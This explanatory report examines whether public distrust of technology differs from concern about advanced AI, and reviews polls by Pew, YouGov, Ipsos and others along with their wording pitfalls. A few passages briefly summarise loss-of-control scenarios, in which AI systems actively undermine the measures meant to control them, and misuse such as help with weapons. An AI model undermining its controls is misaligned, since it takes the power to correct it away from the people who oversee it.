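# Public distrust of technology and concern about advanced AI: how to tell them apart, and what the difference means for AI safety advocacy

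## Two different reasons to oppose AI

People oppose artificial intelligence (AI) for different reasons. Some distrust new technology in general and see AI as the latest example. Some dislike what AI is doing now to their work, their privacy or their children's schooling. Others welcome most technology but worry that future AI systems at least as capable as people might escape human control or help someone cause a catastrophe. This last worry usually motivates AI safety advocacy, the organised effort to reduce the risks of advanced AI through research, public argument, law or slower development. Advocates disagree about whether people who distrust technology in general help their cause, harm it or barely affect it.

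A pollster asks two hypothetical people, Joan and Martin, whether AI development should speed up, continue at its current pace or slow down. Both say it should slow down. Joan, a retired bookkeeper, owns a phone that only makes calls, closed her social media accounts years ago and will queue ten minutes for a cashier to avoid a self-checkout. She sees AI as another technology to avoid. Martin writes software, uses AI at work every day, hopes gene therapy will cure inherited diseases and wants his country to build nuclear power stations. But he fears that a company will build a system cleverer than its makers and then be unable to stop it.

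Joan and Martin appear in the same column of the results, and real polls have the same problem. A poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC found that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026), but the people the reporters interviewed had very different concerns. A truck driver in Minnesota pictured driverless lorries on the motorway day and night. A science teacher in Utah, who uses AI to write assignments, wanted to protect children and privacy. A woman in Albuquerque feared that AI would make people lazy and cost them personal connections, but she was not bothered by how fast it was developing.

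### Four attitudes that can produce the same answer

Joan's attitude is **general distrust of technology**, the view that new technology or technical progress in general tends to make life worse or is out of control. Its strength varies widely. Joan only wants to be left alone with her old phone, while the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a group called Anti-Tech Revolution that wants to dismantle the whole technological system by legal and non-violent means. The institute distinguishes that group from Pause AI, which campaigns only about AI.

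The truck driver and the teacher express **concern about AI in daily life**, which is worry about AI's current or near-term effects on jobs, schooling, privacy, art, electricity bills and human contact. People can feel it without disliking technology. ZNetwork's *Critics of AI aren't anti-tech extremists* objects to labelling all these complaints "anti-tech", since a teacher who doubts that AI helps pupils learn has little specific in common with a novelist suing over copyright, or with a town whose water and electricity supply suffers because of a data centre. ZNetwork is a left-wing outlet arguing a case, but this point holds whether or not one accepts the rest of its argument.

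Martin's attitude is **concern about advanced AI**, the worry that future systems at least as capable as people could escape human control or enable catastrophes. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares share this worry. The website for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a page headed *Are you anti-technology?*, where they answer no. They champion nuclear energy, human intelligence augmentation and medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers. They even think industrial Britain was right to burn coal, though it caused a great deal of lung cancer. They make an exception for superintelligent AI because of the scope of the risk. In their view, an inventor may gamble with his own life, or with the lives of customers who understand the danger, but not with the whole human species. Even readers who find their estimate of the danger far too high can see that their objection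 is different from Joan's.

**Distrust of technology companies** concerns who builds and sells the technology. It can go with any of the attitudes above, or with none of them. jasmi.news' *AI populism's warning shots* uses "AI populism" for the view that AI is an elite political project which out-of-touch billionaires push onto an unwilling public. Somebody could hold that view and still welcome an AI system run by a public library. An interviewee in the Harvard Gazette (2026) made a related complaint, that companies put AI into people's devices and software upgrades without asking, and that they promote a future in which many people do not see themselves. Joan would agree, but so might someone who loves gadgets and wants to be able to turn the AI off.

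Researchers who study opinion on AI distinguish attitudes toward the technology from trust in the companies that develop it. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law et al., 2025) reviewed surveys, mainly from North America and Europe, and found mixed feelings about AI itself and low to moderate trust in technology companies to govern themselves. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 American adults, respondents tended to doubt that AI companies would manage AI responsibly on their own. Yet most thought the United States needs to develop AI to compete, and very few wanted to stop its development.

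A pollster with time for a few follow-up questions could tell Joan from Martin.

| Follow-up question | Joan | Martin | What a "yes" points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you expect the next big invention, whatever it is, to make life worse? | Yes | No | General distrust of technology |
| If AI never became more capable than it is today, would you still want it slowed? | Yes | No | Concern about AI in daily life, or general distrust |
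| If AI did no harm to jobs, schools or privacy, would you still want it slowed? | Yes | Yes | Concern about advanced AI, or general distrust |
| Would you drop your objection if people you trust ran the companies? | No | No | Distrust of technology companies |

Martin's last answer may look odd, but he thinks nobody yet knows how to control such a system, so honest managers would not reassure him much. Someone who thinks the engineering is solvable but the companies are too greedy to do it properly would say yes. Most people's views are less tidy than either of these. The Minnesota truck driver put jobs first, then brought up *The Terminator*, the film in which machines turn on people, and said he did not know where it would all land.

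### What Martin is afraid of

One of the two parts of Martin's fear concerns the machine itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, uses "loss of control" for scenarios in which one or more AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice is not a loss of control, because its owner can switch it off.

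The experts disagree about how likely this is. Some think outcomes as bad as human extinction are plausible, while others expect that AI will never gain the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time. They did agree, on evidence up to December 2025, that AI systems did not yet have those abilities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) repeats this judgement but notes growing evidence that AI systems have some of the separate skills involved. The concern is therefore mostly about future systems, which is why this report calls it concern about "advanced" AI.

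The Singapore document counts two things as loss of control: AI systems actively undermining the measures meant to control them, and people passively handing over control, one decision at a time. Martin means the active kind. If a pollster asked Joan whether humans are losing control to machines, she would say they lost it around the time everybody started staring at phones. The survey would again record the same answer for both of them.

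Martin also fears catastrophic misuse, in which somebody uses an AI system to do harm on a huge scale. For instance, a chatbot might help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon, or an attacker might use AI to break into the computers that keep a power grid running. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons.

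The same experts also count non-catastrophic harms as malicious use, including scams, fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images. Someone who fears these is concerned about AI in daily life. CBS News reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and that even more worry that people will use the models to harm others. The larger group presumably includes both people thinking of engineered plagues and people thinking of a fraudster imitating a grandchild's voice, but the answer alone does not distinguish them.

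### Supports, conflicts or orthogonal

Suppose a campaign group wants a law requiring independent testing of the most capable AI systems before release. Does it help the group that there are many people like Joan?

General distrust of technology *supports* AI safety advocacy if it adds backing for the same measures. The test is whether distrustful people back a specific measure, rather than just "regulation", and whether they bring support it would otherwise have lacked. A case that comes close is the defeat of a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws in the United States, which 99 senators voted to strike down. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht calls this one of the safety field's few recent victories and credits genuine popular opposition, which the broadcaster Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn channelled. He is arguing against mass campaigning, so he had no reason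 to exaggerate the public's role. He also holds that support for AI regulation comes mostly from outside the safety arguments, and says a movement would have to draw on worries about jobs, the environment and inequality, as well as anti-technology sentiment. He does not say how much each of these contributed to the vote, so the case shows that outsiders can help but not that people like Joan did.

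Distrust *conflicts* with AI safety advocacy when it leads people to support measures that defeat the advocates' aims, or to oppose measures that advocates favor. A law that banned AI from consumer products but let companies build whatever they like in private would give Joan her quiet phone. It would do nothing for Martin and might leave him worse off, since Leicht warns that confining advanced models to internal use in the laboratories can look like a win but be counterproductive. Joan would also surely vote against human intelligence augmentation, which Yudkowsky and Soares champion.

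The other way is by discrediting the advocates. The Roots of Progress, a blog sympathetic to technological progress, complains that safety is a favourite argument of anyone who opposes any new technology, and that sincere worriers attract cynical allies who want to keep competitors out. A reader who has absorbed that history will suspect that Joan's motive lies behind Martin's argument, or call them both Luddites, after the nineteenth-century workers who broke machines. Fortune's *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent* (2026) reports that after an attack on the home of Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, some people online blamed "AI doomers" as a group. The accused man had a manifesto about human extinction, so the damage came from someone who shared Martin's concern. The case is evidence that guilt by association happens, but not that general distrust of technology causes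 it.

The two attitudes are *orthogonal* if knowing one tells you little about the other. Suppose that 30 adults in every 100 distrust technology in general, and 30 fear loss of control. If the attitudes are orthogonal, about 9 people hold both, because the fear is as common among the distrustful as among everybody else. If 20 people hold both, then two thirds of the distrustful fear loss of control, compared with one in seven of the rest, and Joan's views on smartphones tell you a lot about her views on AI. Perfect independence is unlikely. *Conditional Values* (2026), a study of attitudes to AI in many countries, describes general optimism about science and people's judgement of AI as "related but distinct", with a link whose strength varies from place to place. But that finding is about whether people think well of AI, and somebody can think well of it today and still share Martin's fear.

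These relations concern different questions, so they are not three points on one scale with orthogonal as the neutral middle. Suppose that, among the same invented 100 adults, everyone who holds either attitude would sign a petition to slow AI down. If the attitudes are orthogonal, 51 people sign (30 plus 30, less the 9 counted twice). If 20 people hold both, 40 sign, and if the two groups are identical, 30 do. The less the attitudes overlap, the more signatures distrust of technology adds. A policy can therefore have strong support even when the attitudes are orthogonal, provided that both groups want the same policy.

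That proviso matters because Joan and Martin would both support a slower pace but could differ on other policies. A rule that shops must keep some human cashiers would please Joan and leave Martin indifferent, while compulsory testing of the most capable models might please Martin and leave Joan indifferent. Joan might even oppose public funding for AI safety research because she thinks it helps companies sell AI.

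Agreement on a policy doesn't settle whether the two should campaign together, because an alliance also involves each side's reputation, leaders and future demands. Humans First, a conservative group critical of AI, grew out of the Center for AI Safety, an organisation that works on the risks of advanced AI. Humans First's new chair, the former Tea Party leader Amy Kremer, said that the "monster of social media" and the lack of regulation had moved her to join, according to the Miami Herald. Joan might have given the same reason. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* offers a hopeful view, in which worries about jobs, surveillance and cyberattacks lead people to worry about loss of control, though it grants that safety advocates have long feared that everyday issues would push extinction off the agenda. Leicht expects instead that anti-corporate and anti-technology feeling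 would bring people into the movement and then steer it. Both are predictions about how organisations behave over years, so a correlation between two survey answers can't settle them. Distrust of technology may be compatible with AI safety advocacy in attitudes, policies or alliances but not in all three, so each needs a separate test.

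## Measuring distrust of technology in general

Any such test starts with measuring how much a person distrusts technology in general. Pollsters ask for an overall judgment of progress, ask whether people agree with one blunt statement, or combine answers to several statements into a score. The choice changes the result a great deal. Depending on the question, a pollster can report that most people think technical progress is destroying our lives, or that fewer than one in ten Americans think the effect of science has been mostly bad.

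### A single verdict on progress

The World Values Survey, which gives the same questionnaire to representative samples in many countries, asks whether, "all things considered", the world is "better off, or worse off, because of science and technology". Respondents answer on a scale from 1 ("a lot worse off") to 10 ("a lot better off"). Researchers call a high score science-and-technology optimism, and a low score is the closest the survey comes to measuring general distrust of technology.

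Low numbers are rare in the United States. IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024), an entry in a public catalogue of survey data, lists the answers of 2,596 Americans in 2017. Of these, 728 chose 10, and only 214, or 8%, chose a number from 1 to 4. Another 356 chose 5. On a scale from 1 to 10 the true middle is 5.5, so a 5 falls on the "worse off" side, but almost twice as many people chose 5 as chose 6, and many of them presumably meant "neither". Anyone who counts them as hostile raises the hostile share from 8% to 22%. (These are raw counts, without the weights that correct for groups the survey over- or under-represents.)

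Other countries look similar at this level of detail. Nisbet and Nisbet's *The Public Face of Science Across the World* analysed answers collected from 81,000 people in 54 countries between 2010 and 2014. It averaged the verdict question with two similar ones, and every country scored about 6 or higher. People in richer and freer countries tended to be less optimistic, which fits an older theory that the public grows more ambivalent about the costs of new technology as an economy advances. The survey repeated the verdict question in its newest wave, and *Conditional Values* uses provisional data from that wave, with fieldwork that began in 2024 or 2025 depending on the country. Its researchers kept the question as a separate measure because the only candidate to pair with it was about whether policy should follow scientific evidence, which they thought was a different judgement.

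A single number hides mixed feelings. Somebody who thinks medicine is wonderful and social media is ruinous may choose a 6, and so may somebody who has never thought about it. Nisbet and Nisbet therefore built a second score for reservations, using statements such as the claim that science breaks down people's ideas of right and wrong. The two scores were only weakly correlated, so reservations are not simply the reverse of optimism. Americans averaged 7.2 for optimism and 5.0 for reservations. The reservations score is rough, though. Answers to its three statements were not very consistent with each other, and none of the statements mentions danger, so the score would pick up a devout person's doubts about science more easily than Joan's doubts about phones.

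The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, lets respondents give a mixed answer. In its October 2025 survey of 5,111 American adults, 61% said science had had a mostly positive effect on society, 7% said mostly negative, and 31% said the positive and negative effects were equal (Kennedy and Kikuchi, 2026, *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?*). The question doesn't mention technology, so Joan might answer "mostly positive" because she is grateful for penicillin, while still keeping her phone in a drawer.

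### Agreeing with one blunt statement

In the ninth edition of its Global Trends survey, the polling company Ipsos asked people in 43 markets whether technical progress is destroying our lives, and 56% thought so. This feeling has risen significantly over ten years, according to Ipsos' *Technowonder*.

In an earlier edition of Ipsos' *Technowonder*, 57% of people agreed that technical progress is destroying our lives, but 71% agreed that we need modern technology to solve future problems. The survey covered 50,237 adults in 50 countries between February and April 2024 (Ipsos iSay, *Is Your Boss an Algorithm?*, 2026). Since only 29% did not agree that we need modern technology, at least 28% must have agreed with both statements. That is about half of those who said technical progress is destroying our lives, so the 57% figure is weak evidence of a majority against technology.

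The General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, includes the statement "science makes our way of life change too fast". In 2022, 47% of 1,235 respondents agreed, according to *Science and Technology*, a report from NCSES, the US government's statistical agency for science. But 88% also agreed that science and technology would bring more opportunities for the next generation, so at least 74% of those who thought change was too fast also expected good to come of it. Agreement is a weak sign of distrust in any case, since someone could agree with AI in mind, and so could a nurse learning her third records system in five years.

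Both statements are also weakened by acquiescence, the tendency of some people to agree with whatever a pollster puts to them. Offering the opposite view as an equal choice can reduce it. Pew Research Center's *Survey question wording and topline* (2023) has the results of a question that did this, put to 8,842 adults in autumn 2023. Asked whether developments in science were changing our way of life too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace, 33% said too quickly and 51% said about the right pace. The 33% is 14 points below the previous year's agree/disagree result. The wording and the samples also differed, so acquiescence probably accounts for only part of the gap.

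The 2018 General Social Survey provides indirect evidence of the same habit. Among people who did worst on a short test of scientific facts, 61% agreed that science makes life change too fast, compared with 36% of those who did best (National Science Board, 2020). People who find a question hard may lean towards "agree", but people who know less science may really feel more hurried by it. These figures cannot separate the two explanations.

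Small changes in wording can also create the appearance of trends that never happened. NORC's *Americans' Evolving Views on Science* (2025) found that 29% of 1,122 adults agreed in September 2025 that science changes life too quickly, and compared this with 41% in 1998. The catalogue entry for the General Social Survey's *scichng* question shows that the survey used this version only in 1988, when 595 people agreed and 854 disagreed. That is 41% agreement, so "1998" looks like a mistake for 1988. The 1988 version begins "One trouble with science is" and offers only "agree" and "disagree", whereas the 2022 statement came with four levels of agreement. Someone who missed these differences and compared the 47% who agreed in 2022 with the 29% in 2025 would conclude that concern about science changing life too quickly had fallen sharply in three years.

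### Several statements combined into a score

The wording of a single survey statement can distort the results, and a scale of several statements partly corrects for this. For *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (2023), O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues wrote a four-statement techno-scepticism scale and tested it in two small pilot surveys. In spring 2021 they gave it to 3,524 American adults and to 425 master's students who were finishing a course on AI.

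Martin is a hard case for the scale. Suppose he answers from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Martin's points | What he is thinking of |
|---|---|---|
| "New technologies are more about making profits rather than making peoples' lives better" | 4 | Social media and AI companies |
| "I am worried about where all this technology is leading" | 5 | AI that nobody can control |
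| "Technology has become dangerous and unmanageable" | 2 | Technology as a whole, most of which he thinks is neither |
| "I feel uncomfortable about new technologies" | 1 | His job, which he enjoys |

He scores 12 points, an average of 3, which is the middle of the scale. A simple count therefore rates him as moderately sceptical of technology, even though he welcomes nearly all of it. Nine of his points come from his view of companies and his fear of one future technology.

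O'Shaughnessy and colleagues used a statistical model instead of adding up points. It treats the four answers as signs of one underlying attitude and gives more weight to the statements that reveal that attitude best. The result is in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers spread around the average. A simplified example shows how the weights affect a score. If the average answer to each statement is 3, with an SD of 1, Martin is 1 and 2 SD above average on the first two statements, and 1 and 2 SD below on the last two. With equal weights he scores zero. If the last two statements count double, he scores half an SD below average, and if the first two count double, half an SD above it. Half an SD is about the gap that the study found between the public (0.06) and the AI students (−0.45).

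All four statements are also worded so that agreeing signals scepticism, and someone who agrees out of habit therefore scores as a techno-sceptic. The researchers included four questions to catch people who were not reading, and dropping the least attentive quarter of respondents changed the results little. This suggests that random clicking is not a serious problem, but a polite, attentive person can still agree with everything. Reversing two of the statements, for example by making one praise new technology, would address this better.

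*AI, Social Media, and the Politics of Anti-technology*, by the political scientists Zilinsky and Zeitzoff, presents a broader scale, tested on two samples of Americans. Its three parts cover social media, AI, and what they call concerns about modernity. As they explain in DC Journal, the social media part deals with surveillance, loneliness and nastier politics, the AI part runs from pessimism to optimism, and the modernity part has statements such as "modern technology prevents us from living in harmony with nature". Zilinsky and Zeitzoff found that the three parts are related closely enough to form one general anti-technology orientation.

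That is a strength for describing the public, but including AI is a serious problem for explaining what the public thinks of AI, because the measure already contains part of the answer. Suppose the three parts were unrelated and had the same spread, and a researcher added them up. The total would still have a correlation of 0.58 with the AI part (one divided by the square root of three), on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. The researcher could then report that distrust of technology strongly predicts distrust of AI, when the correlation arose only because the total includes the AI part. Anyone who wants to test the link should drop the AI statements and use the other two parts.

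Scales without statements about AI are less likely to measure views on AI, but they still can. In spring 2021, before ChatGPT, the phrase "where all this technology is leading" may have suggested surveillance or driverless cars. Many people who read it now will think of AI first, so the same wording may have become partly a question about AI.

The word "technology" is also vague, and the questions leave people to supply their own example. The modernity part of Zilinsky and Zeitzoff's scale names smartphones, and another part is entirely about social media. A parent who wants phones out of schools and a malaria vaccine in every clinic could score high on both parts. Joan might give the World Values Survey a 3 if she pictures a self-checkout and a 7 if she remembers her cataract operation. A pollster can reduce the problem by naming several kinds of technology, including some that people rarely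 think of as technology, like water treatment.

### Distrust of the companies

The profit statement in the four-item scale raises a separate difficulty. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues included it deliberately because they count cynicism about the people who develop technology as part of techno-scepticism. That definition is defensible, but it means that someone who thinks drug companies overcharge for drugs that work very well scores higher on techno-scepticism.

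Journalists and researchers call the turn against large technology companies the "techlash". *Techlash?*, a study by the Knight Foundation and the polling firm Gallup, describes Americans of both parties as believing that these companies have too much power and do more harm than good. Their worries include misinformation, election interference and data privacy. Some respondents were probably also tired of the devices, but the study is about companies, so it cannot be used to measure distrust of technology in general.

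Americans do seem to distinguish scientists from business leaders when polls ask about them separately. In the October 2025 survey that Kennedy and Kikuchi report, 77% had at least a fair amount of confidence that scientists act in the public's best interests, while 37% had as much confidence in business leaders. (The question covered all business leaders, so it is only a rough guide to views of technology firms.) Confidence can also change for reasons that have little to do with either group. Between 2020 and 2023 it fell for all eight groups in the surveys, including the military, police officers and school principals, so the drop in trust in scientists was partly a general drop in trust.

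### Trends since 1957

The longest record suggests that American attitudes toward science and technology have been fairly stable. *Citizen attitudes toward science and technology, 1957–2020* (Miller, Laspra and colleagues, 2024) assembled American surveys covering 63 years. It used confirmatory factor analysis, which checks whether people's answers fit a pattern specified beforehand. The pattern that fitted had two dimensions, so each person gets two scores instead of a single position between "for" and "against", and it stayed relatively stable throughout the period. Each survey interviewed different people, however, so the record describes the public as a whole and cannot show whether individuals changed their minds. The paper also found that trust in scientific expertise became polarised during Donald Trump's first presidency, but that public support for science did not fall between 2016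 and 2020.

Agreement with the "change too fast" statement has varied more. In 1979, 53% of 1,635 Americans agreed with it, according to the National Science Board's *Public assessment of whether science makes life change too fast* (2018). Agreement fell to between 36% and 41% in the 1990s and to 33% in 2004, then jumped to 44% in 2006. NCSES gives an average of 50% for 2014 to 2022. The apparent return to the unease of the 1970s may partly reflect changes in the surveys used. The series joins three survey programmes, and the 11-point jump came when the source changed from a University of Michigan consumer survey to the General Social Survey. Within the General Social Survey alone, agreement has varied between 42% and 52% with no clear direction.

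Pew's question about whether science has had a mostly positive effect shows a clearer and more recent fall. Kennedy and Kikuchi report that the share who thought so was 73% in January 2019, 57% in October 2023 and 61% in October 2025. Between 2019 and 2025, the "equal" answer rose by eight points and "mostly negative" by four, so most of the people who stopped answering "mostly positive" seem to have moved to the middle. The fall was mainly among Republicans, from 70% to 51%, and it began around the time of the COVID-19 pandemic. That timing suggests a dispute about public health more than one about machines. If this series were used to measure distrust of technology, it would therefore show a rise that may well have been caused mainly by disputes over masks and vaccines.

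### How many people are hostile to all of it

We can estimate from the surveys how many people are against technology in general and how many have mixed views. The answers to the verdict questions show this directly. For the blunt statements, the best available method is to pair the complaint with a favourable statement from the same survey and calculate the minimum number of people who agreed with both.

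| Survey | Hostile | Mixed | No complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey, US, 2017 (2,596 people) | 8% (chose 1–4) | 21% (chose 5–6) | 70% (chose 7–10) |
| Pew, US, October 2025 (5,111) | 7% | 31% | 61% |
| General Social Survey, US, 2022 (1,235) | At most 12% | At least 35% | 53% |
| Ipsos, 50 countries, 2024 (50,237) | At most 29% | At least 28% | 43% |

The three American surveys agree fairly well, although they use quite different questions. About one adult in ten, or somewhat fewer, is hostile on balance, and roughly a fifth to a third have mixed views, or more if complaints about speed count. The share hostile to all technology is probably smaller still, since someone who thinks the effect of science has been mostly negative may still want ambulances to carry defibrillators. Zilinsky and Zeitzoff reached a compatible conclusion with a much longer scale, writing in DC Journal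 that most people fall in the middle and only a minority of voters are anti-technology.

The estimate for the wider world is much looser. The Ipsos figures only set an upper limit of 29% on the share of people who are consistently hostile to technology, which would be a large minority if the true share were near that limit. But even at 29%, the headline figure counts about twice as many people as are consistently hostile. The rest of the people it counts think both that technical progress is destroying our lives and that we can't do without it.

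## Comparing views of AI with views of other technologies

About one American in ten is hostile to science or technology on balance, but roughly half are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. General distrust therefore looks too rare to explain all the unease about AI. However, the two figures come from differently worded questions, and wording can change results substantially. A fairer test asks the same people about AI and other technologies in the same words. If opposition to AI were only general distrust, people would rate AI about as they rate smartphones or television, and their views of AI would worsen when their views of technology did.

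A big gap between ratings of AI and ratings of other technologies would show that general distrust of technology doesn't fully explain concern about AI, but it would not show that distrust plays no part. Suppose everybody rated AI exactly three points below computers on a ten-point scale. AI would be much less popular, yet a person's rating of computers would predict their rating of AI. Averages can't reveal this pattern, so finding it takes regression analysis of individual answers.

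### Six technologies, the same respondents

YouGov, a polling company, asked 2,177 American adults between 18 February and 1 March 2026 whether each of six technologies had had positive or negative effects on society and on their own lives. Respondents also rated "technology" as a whole. The table combines the "very" and "somewhat" answers in YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026) and omits "neither" and "not sure" answers. Some totals may be off by a percentage point because of rounding.

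| | Society: positive | Society: negative | Own life: positive | Own life: negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | 77% | 5% | 72% | 5% |
| The internet | 65% | 16% | 72% | 8% |
| Smartphones | 61% | 21% | 66% | 13% |
| Television | 56% | 15% | 55% | 9% |
| AI | 29% | 43% | 30% | 26% |
| Social media | 26% | 53% | 35% | 30% |
| "Technology" | 49% | 26% | 62% | 11% |

People rate AI lower than most technologies. Computers are 48 points ahead of AI for their effect on society, and television is 27 points ahead. But more people think social media has harmed society than think AI has, and the two get similar ratings for their effect on people's own lives.

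Age can explain at most part of why the public views AI much as it views social media and far less favorably than computers. People have had decades to get used to computers, and they may be kinder to technologies older than their own memories. But Facebook opened in 2004, three years before the first iPhone, and smartphones have a far better reputation than social media.

The harms people have in mind probably matter more. When YouGov asked about technology's effects, 84% of respondents were concerned about misinformation, 83% about personal privacy, 79% about children's development and 76% about government surveillance. These are familiar complaints about social media, and they extend easily to AI that writes plausible text and takes in whatever people type, but much less easily to a spreadsheet. YouGov did not ask which technology people blamed for which harm, so this is an inference.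 *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, offers some support for it. About seven in ten expected AI to make their personal information less secure, and 3% expected it to become more secure.

Another likely reason is who controls the technology. Nine in ten of YouGov's respondents trusted themselves to use technology responsibly, but only 47% trusted technology companies to. A home computer mostly does what its owner tells it, whereas a company decides what a social media feed shows and how a chatbot answers. Company control might also explain why more respondents saw a negative effect from AI on society (43%) than on their own lives (26%). For computers, both figures were 5%. The ratings of AI also rest on less experience, since 44% said its effect on their own lives had been neither positive nor negative, or that they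 weren't sure.

The age groups give the clearest sign that views of AI depend on more than general distrust of technology. Among people aged 65 and over, 86% thought computers had been good for society, compared with 74% of those under 30. For smartphones, the figures were 71% and 58%, so Joan, with her old phone, is not typical of her generation. But the older group was no more positive about AI. Only 29% of them thought it had been good for society, compared with 31% of the younger group. The pattern was similar by party, with Democrats more positive than Republicans about computers (83% to 76%) but less positive about AI (28% to 33%).

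YouGov also asked how concerned people were that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race. Overall, 41% were very or somewhat concerned and 45% were not. People who had worked in the technology industry were about as concerned (43%), which suggests that this fear doesn't come mainly from unfamiliarity with technology. The main difference was that they were surer of their answer. 51% were unconcerned and about 6% were undecided, compared with 14% undecided overall.

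That result is tentative because only 16% of respondents, about 350 people, had ever worked in the technology industry, so the poll could have missed a difference of several points. Respondents also decided for themselves what counted as the industry, and someone who once sold phones could reasonably have said yes. The question doesn't mention AI, so a person thinking of nuclear weapons would count as concerned. Still, the result suggests that many others in the industry share the fear for humanity that Martin, who writes software, feels.

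### What question wording changes

YouGov's respondents come from an opt-in panel, which anyone can join. In the Our World in Data article *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) left out opt-in polls because they can be badly biased. He cites one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew Research Center put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, 3% agreed.

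This is a good reason to doubt the exact percentages in YouGov's table, but a weaker reason to doubt the ranking. The same people rated all six technologies, and careless respondents would tend to give AI and computers similar marks, which would shrink the gap between them.

Roser compared five surveys that recruited people at random, and in every one more people were negative than positive about AI. The size of the gap varied a great deal. Pew Research Center offered a middle answer, "equally concerned and excited", which 37% chose. Another 52% were more concerned and 9% more excited, a ratio of nearly six to one. But in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 89% picked a side, with 55% expecting AI to do more harm and 34% more good, a ratio of about three to two.

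Almost all of that difference is in the positive share, which was 9% in Pew's survey and 34% in Quinnipiac's. The negative shares were similar, at 52% and 55%. This suggests that many people in Pew's middle group think AI will do more good than harm but aren't excited about it. The comparison is imperfect because "concerned" and "harm" mean different things, and because Quinnipiac interviewed people by telephone three months earlier. Still, both surveys give an estimate of about half for the share of Americans who are negative about AI, while the estimate of how many like it depends heavily on which survey is used.

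Answers to questions about human survival also depend on wording. In September 2026, 73% of Quinnipiac's respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", compared with the 41% in YouGov's poll. Naming AI may have raised the figure, but so may the softer wording, since it is much easier to worry that a threat could potentially arise than that a technology "will cause" the end. The polls also differed in date and method, so the 32-point gap doesn't measure how much more people fear AI than other technologies.

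Answers to polls about AI depend on the subject of the question as well as its wording. Quinnipiac found that more people saw harm than good in AI's effect on their daily lives and on education, but opinion was divided on its effect on health care.

### Concern has risen along with use

Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) has the best record of how American opinion of AI has changed. Every year since 2021, Pew has asked people whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. The table also gives the share of adults under 30 who use ChatGPT, from Pew's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT* (2026).

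| Year | More excited, all adults | More concerned, all adults | More concerned, ages 50–64 | More concerned, under 30 | Use ChatGPT, under 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18% | 37% | 41% | 31% | – |
| 2022 | 15% | 38% | 43% | 29% | – |
| 2023 | 10% | 52% | 59% | 42% | 33% |
| 2024 | 11% | 51% | 56% | 39% | 43% |
| 2025 | 10% | 50% | 52% | 47% | 58% |
| 2026 | 9% | 52% | 47% | 55% | 61% |

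Nearly all of the rise from 37% to 52% happened between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. A change in the question's wording can't explain it. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) lists a different version only for 2021, when the question began with a short definition of AI and referred to "computer programs". The 2022 result, with the new wording, was almost the same as the 2021 one.

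The national figure has hardly moved since 2023, but concern rose by 13 points among under-30s and fell by 12 among people aged 50 to 64. Under-30s were the least worried age group in 2023, and by 2026 they were more worried than the older group.

Young people were taking up chatbots while their concern about AI was growing. According to Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026), use among all adults grew from a third in 2024 to about half. A small part of that rise may come from a change in the question, since the centre previously asked only people who had heard of chatbots. Under-30s are still the heaviest users of ChatGPT, with people aged 30 to 49 close behind. In 2026, 61% of under-30s used ChatGPT and 55% were more concerned than excited about AI, so if both surveys are accurate, at least 16% were both users and more concerned than excited. In 2023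 the two figures added up to only 75%, so the two groups may not have overlapped at all.

People who distrust technology in general usually avoid what they dislike, as Joan does. Some people who refuse to use chatbots are like her, and six in ten non-users told Gottfried and colleagues that lack of interest was a major reason for not using them. But a 22-year-old who uses a chatbot for her coursework and worries about what AI will do to her may feel that she has no choice.

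Jobs are probably a large part of her worry. The share of under-30s who told Pew Research Center that AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. Gallup (2026), asking about the next ten years, found a similar jump in a single year, from 62% to 75%. But jobs can't explain everything, because people aged 50 to 64 also became slightly more likely to expect job losses (69% to 72%) while becoming less concerned about AI overall. Perhaps workers who expect to retire before the losses arrive worry less about them.

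To complete the test, we would need to know whether views of technology in general worsened over the same years. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that long-run, comparable opinion data on AI are rare, and recent data on technology as a whole are not much better. The closest match is Pew's question about the effect of science, where the "mostly positive" share rose by four points between October 2023 and October 2025, while young people's concern about AI grew. This is weak evidence against a general decline, because the question is about science and the figures cover all adults, not just the young.

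Answers to YouGov's question about technology's effects on society have been unstable. In April 2026, 59% of 1,120 adults thought the effects had been positive, according to YouGov's *Technology and Society* (2026). That is ten points more than two months earlier. The difference is too large to be explained by sampling error alone, and nothing obvious had happened to make Americans fonder of technology. The order of the questions may explain it. In April, employed people had just been asked how much of their work involves computers, the most popular item on the earlier list. In February, people had just been asked how fast technology is advancing.

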